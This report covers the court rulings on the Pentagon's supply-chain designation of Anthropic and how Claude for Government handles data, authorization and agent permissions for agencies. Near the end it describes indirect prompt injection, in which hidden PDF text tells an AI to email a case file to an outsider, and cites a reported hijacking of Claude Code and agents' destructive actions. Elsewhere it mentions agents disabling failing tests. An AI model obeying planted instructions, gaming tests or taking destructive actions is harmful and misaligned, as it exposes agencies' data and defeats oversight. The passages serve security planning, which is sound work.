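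Her second constitutional finding was that the government had denied Anthropic due process by labelling it an adversary and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it notice or a chance to respond. Lin thought a response could have changed the outcome, because the main concern in the memo rested on a technical mistake. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The department and its cloud providers must test any new version before anyone in the department can use it.

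By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude in the middle of an operation, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. This was a more serious concern, because a flaw that a model's maker has deliberately hidden is technically hard to find. But the government gave Lin no evidence that its testing would miss such a flaw. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, which left only the department's distrust of Anthropic to support its case.

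Lin also held that the designation broke the 2010 law. She read that law as aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

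The timing also weakened the government's case, because Hegseth publicly ordered the designation on a Friday and Michael produced the justification for it the following Monday. Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for a few agencies that had taken no part in the ban. She found that eight civilian agencies, including GSA, Treasury and State, had issued final orders against Anthropic without legal authority. On the same claim, she ruled for five others, including Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that their actions were final.

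Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, criticized the ruling for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that a supplier's limits create. Lin said the department could have dealt with that concern by ending the contract.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling of 25 September

Two of the three appeals judges in Washington interpreted the 2018 Act and reached the opposite result. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, holding that Hegseth had not exceeded "any limits on his authority" under the Act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

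Anthropic had argued that every danger in the Act's definition involves bad intent, so "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority disagreed. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the two judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither meaning requires a hostile motive, so the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

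Under this test, a supplier that is able and willing to limit how its product works can be a supply chain risk even if it is honest about those limits. This reading makes practical sense, because a unit that loses a tool during an operation is in the same position whatever the supplier's motives. The majority also held that courts owe the department more deference when it assesses national security.

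Henderson dissented on the meaning of the definition. She concluded from the same text and the Act's legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made much the same criticism. Burke Kappler, the deputy director of its litigation centre, argued that the ruling lets the government use a protection against malicious foreign espionage to put pressure on suppliers in contract negotiations. He said this weakens suppliers' freedom to set their own terms and makes selling to the military riskier for commercial technology firms. CCIA has an interest in the case, since it represents such firms and had joined a brief supporting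 Anthropic, but its concern follows directly from the majority's test. Software licences commonly restrict how customers may use a product, and the ruling gives suppliers little guidance on which restrictions could lead to their exclusion.

### How both rulings can stand

The rulings contradict each other in much of their reasoning. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found no constitutional violation in a designation that Hegseth made on the same day and for largely the same reasons. Neither court reviews the other's decisions, but they ruled on different government actions, so an agency can obey both rulings.

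| Government action | Whom it affected | Position on 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, 27 February | All federal agencies | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out in March and ruled against it in August |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, 27 February | Any company doing business with the military | Lin blocked it in March and ruled it unlawful in August |
| Designation under the 2010 law, 3 March | Suppliers to the department's national security systems | Lin blocked it in March and ruled it unlawful in August |
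| Designation under the 2018 Act, 3 March | The department, and contractors on its work | In force, because the D.C. Circuit upheld it |

The designation under the 2018 Act was enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the September ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Anthropic's win in California mattered most to civilian agencies and companies outside defence work. It also removed a ban that Anthropic estimated could have cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

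On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, with either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and that the court's ruling conflicted with Lin's. Anthropic also warned that US companies now risked punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

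The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on, though Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a ready alternative. In California, the Justice Department did not immediately respond when FedScoop asked in August whether it would appeal Lin's ruling.

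### Who could use Claude on 30 September

Claude for Government became generally available five days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. At that point, the legal position depended on who the user was and, for contractors, whose work they were doing.

| User | Could it use Claude? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian agency | Yes | Lin had blocked the President's directive; the agency still needed its own ATO and a contract |
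| State or city government | Yes | Neither the directive nor the designations applied to it |
| Pentagon office | No | The designation under the 2018 Act was in force |
| Defence contractor, on Pentagon work | No | The same designation covered contractors' work for the department |
| Defence contractor, on other work | Yes | No valid order restricted its other business, including work for civilian agencies |

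Civilian agencies could use Claude but did not have to. Lin left them the right to end a contract with Anthropic for lawful reasons, so an official who preferred another supplier or worried about displeasing the White House could decline to buy Claude. The 180 days Pentagon offices were given to remove Claude had run out on 1 September.

Defence contractors had the hardest time telling which uses of Claude were barred, because a company may use the same software and programmers for military and civilian customers. In March Amodei had told them that the designation affected only the use of Claude "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts. He was discussing the 2010 law, but in April the D.C. Circuit judges described the surviving exclusion in similar terms, as a bar on using Anthropic as a subcontractor on the department's work. Trade associations had told Lin that their members faced "a compliance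 crisis" over products that already contained work done with Claude.

After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The law did not require this, but a contractor with a large Pentagon business and only minor uses for Claude might well decide that dropping it was cheaper than proving it had kept its Pentagon work separate from its work with Claude.

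## From the July beta to the general release on 30 September 2026

Anthropic was rebuilding Claude for Government while courts in California and Washington considered the government's measures against the company. The web application that agencies were using in spring 2026 did not yet include Claude Code or Cowork, but Anthropic told public-sector customers that both would arrive later in the year. Until then, programmers who needed a FedRAMP-authorized environment could use Claude Code through Amazon's or Google's cloud if their agency had its own arrangement with that provider.

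### The July beta

Both tools became available on 7 July, when Anthropic opened the public beta of a desktop application built on the one its commercial customers use. It keeps conversations on the user's computer, while the model runs in the FedRAMP High environment. Agencies could get the application from Anthropic without a separate cloud provider.

The desktop application can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, so for an agency's security staff it was almost a new product. An agency that had signed an ATO for the web version had accepted the risks of a website, so it probably had to assess the desktop application before staff could install it.

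To help with that assessment, Anthropic offered a public guide to configuring the product securely, the formal change notice that FedRAMP requires from suppliers, and a summary of a penetration test, in which testers attack software to find its weaknesses. Only customers who sign a confidentiality agreement can read the notice and the test summary, so outsiders cannot judge how well the application did in the test.

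### Fable 5.1 and the choice of models

Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's new head of global public sector, told the Billington Cybersecurity Summit on 9 September that Fable 5.1, the company's latest frontier model, was now available in Claude for Government. She said that "any agency that requires FedRAMP High can use it", FedScoop reported, and that the desktop application would become generally available in the coming weeks.

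Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 commercially on 1 September, so agencies waited at most eight days for it. By contrast, the models that Amazon offered them in June 2025 were about a year old or older. One launch does not establish a usual delay, and Anthropic promises only that new models typically arrive "shortly after their commercial release".

AWS (2026), which also sells the model, says that Fable 5.1 tells the user when it is stuck instead of reporting success, and that it is less likely to take shortcuts such as disabling a failing test. Both behaviours matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent's user may see only the finished work. Anthropic classes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", so extra policies on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever the model is sold. An agency therefore has to check the model's terms as well as the application's.

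Anthropic keeps the current list of models on a help page called "Model availability in Claude for Government". Administrators decide which models each group of users gets, so staff may not see the whole list. New models appear without any work by the agency's IT staff, but a model that needs a newer version of the application stays hidden until the user updates.

Carlson named one model for this service, Fable 5.1. Announcements about other ways for government to use Claude don't reliably show what else the service offers. For example, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified security teams could use Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in AWS GovCloud. AWS authorizes each model there separately, and that approval doesn't help a benefits office that uses Claude for Government. Carlson also said that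 Mythos and Opus would be available "on the high side", which usually means classified systems.

### What became generally available

The 30 September release covered the desktop application, the portal agencies use to manage it, and a connector to Microsoft 365. Anthropic announced the same day that two other products were entering early access.

| Part | What it does | Status at release |
|---|---|---|
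| Claude Desktop | Offers Chat, Cowork and Claude Code in one application | Generally available |
| Administration portal | Lets an agency manage its users, models, features and spending | Generally available |
| Microsoft 365 connector | Lets Claude Desktop search a user's mail, calendar, files and Teams chats | Generally available |
| Claude Code command-line tool | Lets developers use Claude Code from a terminal | Early access |
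| Claude for Microsoft 365 | Puts Claude inside Microsoft's office applications | Early access |

Anthropic has since merged Chat, the part for simple conversations, with Cowork. Anthropic says that, with the standard home screen, a message now starts a Cowork session on any computer that can run one. Staff who type an ordinary question may therefore start an agent without choosing to.

An agency that wants only a chatbot can still have one, but an administrator has to select the "Chat only" setting. According to Anthropic's changelog for the service, from 10 November switching Chat off has no effect for users who also have Cowork, if their application is up to date.

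This choice matters because some agencies will want to introduce the agent gradually. Carlson said some organizations "are not yet prepared to have the full capabilities" and that a "crawl, walk, run" approach isn't a bad thing.

The portal divides an agency's deployment into levels, according to Anthropic's guide for administrators. The tenant is the agency's whole deployment, run by a small number of tenant administrators. It contains organizations, which are groups of users with their own owners, settings and spending caps. A department could create an organization for each bureau, giving Claude Code to a bureau that writes software and only Chat to one that handles claims. A user can belong to only one organization at a time. Each user also needs a seat tier, which sets which models they can use and how much. Users without a seat tier can sign in but cannot send Claude a message.

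Administrators can set defaults for the whole tenant, one organization or a smaller group of staff. These cover which features are on, what Claude can connect to and what standing instructions it follows. The application checks for changes about every ten minutes, so IT staff don't have to visit each computer or send out new files.

The product was still changing at general availability. Anthropic's changelog marks more than a dozen changes as "breaking", its label for changes that can interrupt an existing setup. One removed an address from which computers had fetched their settings, so any computer still using it received no settings. Another stopped the Code tab from working on older versions of the application. Agencies that delay updates to test them first will find this pace awkward, since waiting too long can cut off part of the service.

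### The two early-access products

The command-line tool and the Code tab both give developers Claude Code through the same government service. In the Code tab, a developer chooses a folder and works in Claude Desktop's window. With the command-line tool, the developer types requests in a terminal, alongside the commands used to build and test software. This suits people who already work in a terminal, or who connect to a remote server that has no graphical desktop. Staff who rarely use a terminal lose little by waiting for the command-line tool.

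The Microsoft connector works inside Claude Desktop. Anthropic says it lets Claude read and search a user's Outlook mail and calendar, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams chats. Claude can reach only what that user can already open. Before anyone can use the connector, an administrator has to register it in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing logins, and approve its permissions.

Claude for Microsoft 365, by contrast, is an add-in that works inside the office application. A user can ask Claude about the open document and have Claude edit it. In Excel, it can read and write cells, formulas, pivot tables and charts, according to Anthropic's *Claude for M365 overview*. A budget analyst could use the connector to find last year's estimates among thousands of SharePoint files, then use the add-in to correct the formulas in the open workbook.

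The connector is read-only by default, but administrators can allow it to send mail, create calendar events and edit files. An agency that does not yet have the add-in can therefore still use Claude to edit Office files, though not from within Word or Excel.

The government add-in may also work in fewer Microsoft applications than the commercial one. Anthropic's overview of the commercial version lists Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook, but its instructions for government administrators don't mention Outlook.

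Neither product appears to have left early access by early December. Anthropic's changelog does not announce general availability for either, though it shows that Anthropic twice raised the minimum version of the command-line tool that the service accepts and corrected a usage chart that had labelled activity in Claude for Microsoft 365 as "Unknown". Administrators see "Coming soon" in place of the switch for any product that Anthropic has not yet opened to their agency.

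### Leaving the web version

Staff who had used the old web application needed Claude Desktop on their computers. A new installation connects to claude.ai, the commercial service, so Anthropic requires one extra setting, the address of the government service. An agency can send the same address to every computer because it contains no password or user information.

Anthropic advises IT departments to install the setting before the application wherever they can. If the application is installed first, a user may sign in to claude.ai by mistake and put government work into a service without a FedRAMP authorization. The setup for managed computers also hides the claude.ai option, but the option remains on computers configured by hand for a trial.

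On Windows, Cowork requires an optional feature called Virtual Machine Platform, which lets the computer run a separate, confined system for Claude's work. The Code tab uses the programming tools on the computer, so a developer may have to install those too.

Old conversations did not move automatically. Anthropic has to enable the import for each organization, and users have to start it from the application's settings, sign in to the old service with a one-time code, and review what will be imported. The email addresses on the old and new accounts must match, which could cause problems for anyone whose work address has changed.

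According to Anthropic, the import copies a user's conversations, including attached files, and the projects the user created. A project is a collection of files and instructions that Claude uses across several conversations. The import leaves out projects that colleagues shared with the user, so a team's shared project is copied only for the person who created it. Chats and projects above a size limit are replaced with a note to contact an administrator.

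Claude ignores the instructions in an imported project until the user has accepted them. This is a sensible precaution because instructions written for a browser chatbot now go to an agent that may be able to edit files, and users may not remember what they wrote a year earlier.

Anthropic then closed the old site to browsers. Its changelog doesn't date the closure, but a later entry refers to 9 November as still to come, so the site closed before then. Saved links to old chats stopped working, and the agency's address for the service now opens the web portal. Anthropic kept improving the import after the closure, so users who had not moved their conversations could still do so.

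### How close the service is to the commercial product

In July Anthropic promised that agencies would get new capabilities "on the same cadence as our commercial users", but on its product page it describes Claude for Government as "not at full feature parity" with Claude Enterprise. The dates of individual releases show where Anthropic has kept its promise.

| Capability | Commercial customers | Claude for Government |
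|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | By 9 September 2026 |
| Cowork, generally available | 9 April 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Add-ins for Microsoft's office applications | Generally available on all paid plans | Early access |
| Claude Meetings, which joins video calls and takes notes | Beta from 12 November 2026 on Team and Enterprise plans | No entry in the changelog |
| Use in a web browser or on a phone | Yes | No |

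Anthropic kept the promise for the new model but not for several of the tools built around it. Anthropic's *Claude for Microsoft 365* confirms that companies on any paid plan can already use the office add-ins, while agencies are still waiting for general availability. Expecting Claude Meetings to reach agencies within three weeks would be unfair, especially since Anthropic has released it commercially only as a beta. The delay with Cowork is better evidence of a lag, but part of that delay came from building the desktop version, so later features may well arrive faster.

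Anthropic has added the Design and Slides tools to the government version in beta, though both are off until an administrator turns them on. It has also brought the merger of Chat and Cowork to agencies. That change reached individual subscribers in September and Claude Enterprise customers only on 23 October, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026).

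The two products have similar administrative features. Both let an agency use its own login system, create and remove accounts automatically, and keep an audit log. The government version also has a Compliance API that lets an agency's software collect activity records, and an Analytics API, in beta, for tracking usage and cost.

The largest gap is the lack of a web or mobile version. Staff could open the previous application in a browser, but they now need a computer with Claude Desktop installed and connected to the government service. This matters little to an analyst who works at one desk, but a building inspector who carries only a phone cannot use the service, and someone who borrows a colleague's computer will not find their earlier conversations on it.

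That last problem follows from keeping conversations on the user's computer, a design some security officials will prefer. Anthropic has added a way to move them to a new computer in a zip file, but an administrator has to turn it on, and both computers must run the same operating system. The file is unencrypted, so anyone who obtains it can read its contents, including any passwords users typed into a chat. An agency that allows these transfers needs a rule for how staff carry the file and when they delete it.

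## Where an agency's data goes and which authorization covers it

With Claude for Government, an agency's data is partly on its own computers and partly in the cloud. FedRAMP certifies cloud services, so the agency has to protect its own computers and account for them in its authorization to operate (ATO).

Suppose a caseworker at a federal benefits office asks Claude to summarize a disability claim and check online whether a rule it cites has changed.

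### From sign-in to answer

The caseworker opens Claude Desktop and chooses to sign in with their organization. According to Anthropic, the application then contacts the Claude for Government service, displays a short pairing code and opens a sign-in page in the browser. The caseworker enters a work email address, and the page sends the browser to the agency's identity provider, the system that already checks staff logins. After logging in there, the caseworker acknowledges a notice about use of the system, checks that the codes in the browser and the application match, and approves the sign-in. If the codes differ, the caseworker may be about to approve someone else's login.

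The service then gives the application a session, a temporary credential that the application encrypts and sends with later requests. It also logs the sign-in under the caseworker's email address. Anthropic's *Available settings* says that by default a session ends after 24 hours without activity but has no maximum length. Someone who uses Claude every working day could sign in on Monday and stay signed in until the weekend. An agency can shorten the idle limit to as little as 15 minutes and set a maximum length.

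Next, the caseworker attaches the claim. Claude Desktop reads the file on the computer, first converting some formats, such as Excel, in the virtual machine that Cowork also uses. It sends the question and the text Claude needs to the Claude for Government service, which passes them to the model inside the FedRAMP High boundary. The answer comes back the same way. A longer task repeats this exchange many times.

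Anthropic says the service records metadata about each request but does not log or retain the text. The metadata must at least identify the user and the model, because administrators can see usage broken down by both. An agency using Fable 5.1 should ask how the promise not to retain text fits with the extra data-retention policies Anthropic attaches to that model.

When the answer arrives, Claude Desktop saves the conversation on the caseworker's disk. Chat and Cowork also write a separate log there of the prompts, Claude's answers, what each tool received and returned, and the caseworker's permission decisions. The application doesn't send that log anywhere.

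Anthropic's statement that conversation content "stays on the user's device" refers to the stored copy. The text of the claim still goes to the cloud, because the model has to process it to produce a summary.

### Web searches and connectors

The caseworker can check the rule on the web only if an administrator has turned on web search, which involves acknowledging a notice about where the data goes. Claude rewrites the question as a generic search query without identifying details and shows the caseworker the exact text for approval. A question that mentions the claimant's name, age and diagnosis might become "disability benefits past work rule 2026". The service then forwards the query to an outside search company. Anthropic says this is the only traffic the service sends out of the FedRAMP High boundary, and that its agreement with the search company forbids that company from keeping the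 data.

Claude does the rewriting and can miss a detail that identifies someone, so the caseworker's approval is an important safeguard. An administrator can give users the option to run searches automatically, without that approval, but an office that handles claims has good reason not to.

To open a web page, by contrast, the application contacts the website directly from the caseworker's computer, and only if the agency has put that site on a list of allowed hosts. If the list is empty, Claude can search for the rule but cannot open the page that contains it. An agency that wants staff to check regulations should add the official sites before it turns on search.

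Connectors also bypass the Claude for Government service. If the claim were in SharePoint, Claude Desktop would fetch it straight from Microsoft over the agency's network. The text Claude reads there then goes to the model as part of the conversation. Claude's authorization does not cover the connected system, so the agency has to check separately that the system may hold the data. This check matters most for connectors that can write to other systems, since Claude could copy text from a well-protected case system into a less protected one.

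### What the agency can log

The service's Compliance API gives agencies a record of administrative activity. Anthropic says the record includes sign-ins, role changes, new access keys and settings changes, but not conversations or files. It goes back only 30 days, so an agency that wants a longer history has to copy the events regularly into its own security system. If the copying stops for more than 30 days, the agency loses any uncopied events older than that.

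The API lists actions by Anthropic's staff without naming the individual. Anthropic says sensitive operations on its side require approval from two people, but an agency cannot identify them through the API.

To record how staff use Claude, the agency has to set up its own server, called a collector, and enter the server's address in the settings. Claude Desktop then reports the user's login name, the model, the length of each request and the tools Claude used. The agency can also include the text of prompts, answers and tool activity, which Anthropic leaves off by default. This text goes only to the agency's collector.

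The collector does not hold a complete record, even with every category turned on. In its general documentation for Claude Desktop, Anthropic warns organizations not to rely on this export alone as a record of what people type, because some messages never produce the relevant entry. By default, the export also cuts off answers and tool content after 61,440 characters. If the collector is down, Claude Desktop drops the entries and keeps running without an error message, so an agency could lose days of records before anyone noticed.

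A collector that holds full conversations also becomes a central store of sensitive case material, and the agency has to protect it accordingly. An agency that mainly wants to know who uses which tools can avoid creating such a store by leaving out the conversation text.

Anthropic receives no usage statistics or error reports from Claude for Government. This protects the agency's privacy but makes support slower, because Anthropic does not know that an agency's computers are crashing until someone sends it a diagnostic report.

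### What follows from storing conversations on the computer

Anthropic says it cannot view an agency's conversations because the service keeps no copy. If that is right, an attacker who broke into Anthropic's storage would find no past conversations, and the company would have none to hand over under a court order. But the agency takes on most of the work of protecting and preserving its conversations.

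Claude Desktop relies on the computer's full-disk encryption, such as BitLocker on Windows or FileVault on a Mac, to protect saved conversations. It does not encrypt them itself. Full-disk encryption protects the conversations if a laptop is stolen while switched off, but not from malicious software running under the user's login. Claude Desktop does use the operating system to encrypt credentials for Microsoft 365 and for connectors that administrators add.

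**Content inspection.** Claude for Government has no built-in data loss prevention, which scans outgoing text for things like Social Security numbers and blocks what should not leave. An agency also cannot route its requests through its own AI gateway. If a caseworker pastes in a paragraph from a classified report, the product will send it to the model. The agency's network proxy may catch it if the proxy can decrypt the traffic. Anthropic says such decryption should work but advises agencies to test it before rollout. The collector can reveal the mistake only after the text has been sent.

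An administrator can write standing instructions telling Claude how to handle sensitive data. Anthropic says these instructions guide Claude's answers but do not enforce anything.

**Backup.** The agency's IT staff have to back up Claude data with their own tools, because Anthropic has no copy to restore if a disk fails. Conversations do not sync between computers, and the agency cannot move the folder that holds them to a network drive. Code sessions are in a different folder from other conversations, and the interactive pages that Claude creates are in a third by default, so a backup has to include all three. Restoring a backup to a computer already in use replaces any Claude data on it.

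Conversation history is tied to the login account on the computer, regardless of which part of the agency the user works for. An investigator who transfers to another bureau and keeps the same computer will still see the old conversations. Anthropic notes in its instructions for moving data that people who share one login on a front-desk computer also share one history.

### Federal records and freedom of information

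Anthropic's security guide covers backup but not the legal duty to keep records, so each agency has to work out how backup relates to that duty.

The Federal Records Act covers recorded information, in any form, that an agency makes or receives while doing public business and keeps, or should keep, as evidence of its decisions and activities or for the value of the information itself. A conversation with Claude can meet that definition, even if it is stored on one employee's laptop.

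How long the agency must keep the caseworker's summary depends on how the office used it. Under the National Archives' general schedule for short-lived records, an agency may destroy working material once the final record exists or once staff no longer need it, whichever is later. The summary would probably count as working material if the caseworker used it only to find the right page of the file. If the office relied on it to deny the claim, it probably belongs in the case file, perhaps with the prompt that produced it.

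An agency therefore cannot leave retention to the application's defaults. Users can also delete conversations by accident. For example, a user who removes chats imported from the earlier web application also deletes every message added to them since the import, and Anthropic warns that this cannot be undone. Copying important output into the official case system as soon as it is used is safer than relying on recovering it from a laptop.

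The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request agency records, with exemptions for material such as private medical details and some internal deliberations. An agency has to make a reasonable search before it can claim an exemption. If a journalist asked how an office had used AI to decide claims, the relevant conversations might be on hundreds of computers, and Anthropic could not search them for the agency. A collector that captured text would make the search much easier, but it has gaps, so the office might still have to check individual computers. States and cities face similar questions under their own public-records laws.

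### Why the authorization is in Palantir's name

Anthropic says Claude for Government runs on Palantir's FedStart platform, so officials who want to verify its FedRAMP High authorization will find it listed under "Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services".

By joining FedStart, Anthropic avoided what AWS's *Palantir FedStart* calls "an onerous and expensive accreditation process". Palantir says its High authorization covers all its products and programmes, including FedStart. Google Cloud says Anthropic was the first software company to use FedStart on Google's infrastructure. An agency's request may therefore depend on Anthropic for the application and the model, Palantir for the authorized environment, and Google for the data centres, if that part of the plan still holds.

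Using Palantir's FedRAMP High environment saves Anthropic from having to certify its own, but Anthropic then depends on Palantir to keep the certification. If FedRAMP withdrew it, or if the two companies stopped working together, Claude for Government would need another High environment. Anthropic has no obvious replacement, since the only authorization it is seeking for its own service is at the Moderate level, for Claude Enterprise. A security failure at Palantir could also affect agencies that have never been Palantir customers.

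Palantir hosts Claude for civilian agencies, but the agencies contract with Anthropic, which also bills them. Palantir can host it despite its large Pentagon business because the supply chain risk designation does not cover civilian agencies' work.

In the April 2025 press release about the partnership, carried by Business Wire, Palantir said FedStart would make Claude available at IL5 as well as FedRAMP High. But Claude for Government still has no IL5 approval.

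### What assessors have checked

FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service* lists a certification date of 19 November 2024. Anthropic joined FedStart five months later and released the desktop application in July 2026, so the original assessment cannot have covered the application or Claude's use of the platform. Suppliers report later additions through change notices and continuing reviews. An official deciding on an ATO therefore needs the current package and the notice about the desktop application.

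The same listing shows six authorizations and 23 reuses. These figures are for Palantir's whole package, so they do not indicate how many agencies have approved Claude.

Several of the assurances that matter most to a caseworker's data rest on Anthropic's own statements, at least for anyone limited to public documents.

| Assurance | Public basis for it |
|---|---|
| Palantir's environment meets the High requirements | FedRAMP certified it after an independent assessment |
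| The desktop application resists attack | A penetration test, with a summary available under a confidentiality agreement |
| The service does not keep the text of requests | Anthropic's documentation |
| Search queries contain no identifying details | Anthropic's description; the user can check each query before it goes out |
| The search company keeps no data | Anthropic's statement about its agreement with the company |
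| Claude Enterprise has suitable controls for CUI | A third party's attestation, available under a confidentiality agreement |

Anthropic's statements may well be accurate, and the FedRAMP package may contain independent evidence for some of them. An agency can request the package from FedRAMP and can ask Anthropic for a security architecture overview and an independent audit report. The promise not to keep text deserves the closest look, because almost everything the caseworker types passes through the service.

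Anthropic has softened its claim about CUI. In a July 2026 copy of its FAQ, Anthropic wrote that Claude Enterprise "meets compliance requirements" for CUI, based on the attestation. It now says that the attestation is not a government authorization and that customers must decide for themselves whether the product is suitable. A contractor that relied on the earlier wording should recheck its decision.

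### Choosing a Claude product for the data

FedRAMP and the Department of War approve cloud services, not AI models, so an agency may be allowed to use the same Claude model with a set of files through one service but not through another. The table follows Anthropic's published comparison.

| Product | FedRAMP High | IL5 | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | Yes | No | In pilot |
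| Claude Enterprise | No | No | No |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Yes, in AWS GovCloud | Yes, in AWS GovCloud | No |
| Claude Gov models in Amazon Bedrock | No | No | Yes |
| Claude on Google Cloud Vertex AI | Yes, with Google's Assured Workloads | No | No |
| Claude Code or Claude Desktop through the agency's own cloud | Depends on the cloud region | Depends on the cloud region | Ask the account team |

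Anthropic also sells programmers direct access to its models through the Claude API. The API has no FedRAMP authorization, even when a customer pays for it through AWS. Claude Enterprise also doesn't gain Amazon's authorization when a customer buys it on Amazon's marketplace.

Anthropic's comparison excludes ordinary Claude in Bedrock from classified work, but the same page also says Claude is available through Bedrock in AWS's Secret and Top Secret regions. The second statement probably refers to the Claude Gov models, which have their own row in the comparison. Anthropic gives no details of the classified pilot of Claude for Government. Pentagon offices cannot use any of these products while the designation is in force, whatever approvals the products have.

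Anthropic has no confirmed date for Claude Enterprise's Moderate authorization, which would not change that product's row in the table anyway.

Claude for Government is the natural choice for the benefits office. Disability claims are usually CUI, which the service accepts along with information rated high under FIPS 199. Caseworkers also get a finished application. An office with federal tax information or criminal justice records could use it too, but additional rules apply to that data. Anthropic says such agencies typically use one of its FedRAMP High routes "inside an environment their security team has approved".

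An aerospace company working for NASA might instead have technical drawings covered by ITAR, the US export rules for military technology. Anthropic directs such customers to Claude in Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud. Bedrock is mainly for programmers, but Anthropic's *The full Claude Desktop experience on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry* (2026) announced in June that organizations could run all of Claude Desktop through their own cloud accounts. The aerospace company's engineers could then use the same kind of application as the caseworker. One default differs in this setup, where Anthropic receives crash reports and usage statistics, but not the text of conversations, unless the customer turns this reporting off.

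A city clinic with patient records may not need FedRAMP. It could use Claude Enterprise in the configuration Anthropic offers for HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and sign an agreement that sets out Anthropic's duties for the data. In July, Anthropic excluded web search from that agreement, so the clinic should check which features the agreement covers now. The clinic also has to follow its state's rules. Texas, for instance, certifies cloud services itself, and the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) covers Claude Enterprise in the browser, on the desktop and at the command line.

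## What Claude may do on an agency's computers

Claude can act as an agent in Cowork and Claude Code, so an agency that adopts Claude for Government must decide in advance which files Claude can change, which networks its commands can reach, and which actions need a person's approval first.

Agents do some of their damage through plain mistakes. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints from users of AI agents, of which 622 involve destructive actions. In about four-fifths of all the reports, users lost nothing or nothing they couldn't recover, but 121 describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and the project has no count of sessions that went well, so the figures show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

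Other damage can come from hostile instructions hidden in material that Claude reads. Suppose someone suing the government sends its lawyers a PDF with a line in white text that instructs any AI to email the case file to an outside address. Claude receives both the lawyer's request and the PDF as text, and it may follow the hidden line instead of the request. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and web pages as places where attackers can put such instructions. A chatbot that followed the hidden line could only give the lawyer a misleading answer, but an agent with access to email could send the file.

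Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic responded that the product was working as designed.

### Where Claude's commands run

Claude runs commands for tasks such as converting a spreadsheet, sorting files or testing a program. Anthropic's security guide for administrators describes different limits for each part of the product.

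| Mode | Where commands run | Files within reach | Networks within reach | What needs approval by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | Files the user attaches, and Claude's own working folder | Sites on the agency's list of allowed hosts | Each web search; connector actions |
| Cowork | In the same kind of virtual machine | Folders the user attaches, and folders an administrator has listed | Sites on the same list | Each web search; connector actions; adding another folder |
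| Code in Claude Desktop, on Mac or Linux | On the computer itself, in a sandbox | Commands can change files in permitted folders, and can read anything the user can open | Sites on the same list | Nothing for commands inside the sandbox |
| Code in Claude Desktop, on Windows | On the computer itself, with no sandbox | Anything the user's account can read or change | Anything the computer can reach | Depends on the permission mode the user selects |
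| Claude Code command-line tool | On the computer itself, in a sandbox if that setting is on | Anything the user's account can reach, less what the sandbox blocks | Sites on the same list while the sandbox is on | Depends on the permission mode the user selects |

The network column covers running commands and, in Chat and Cowork, opening web pages. The list of hosts does not restrict web searches or connectors, which use other routes.

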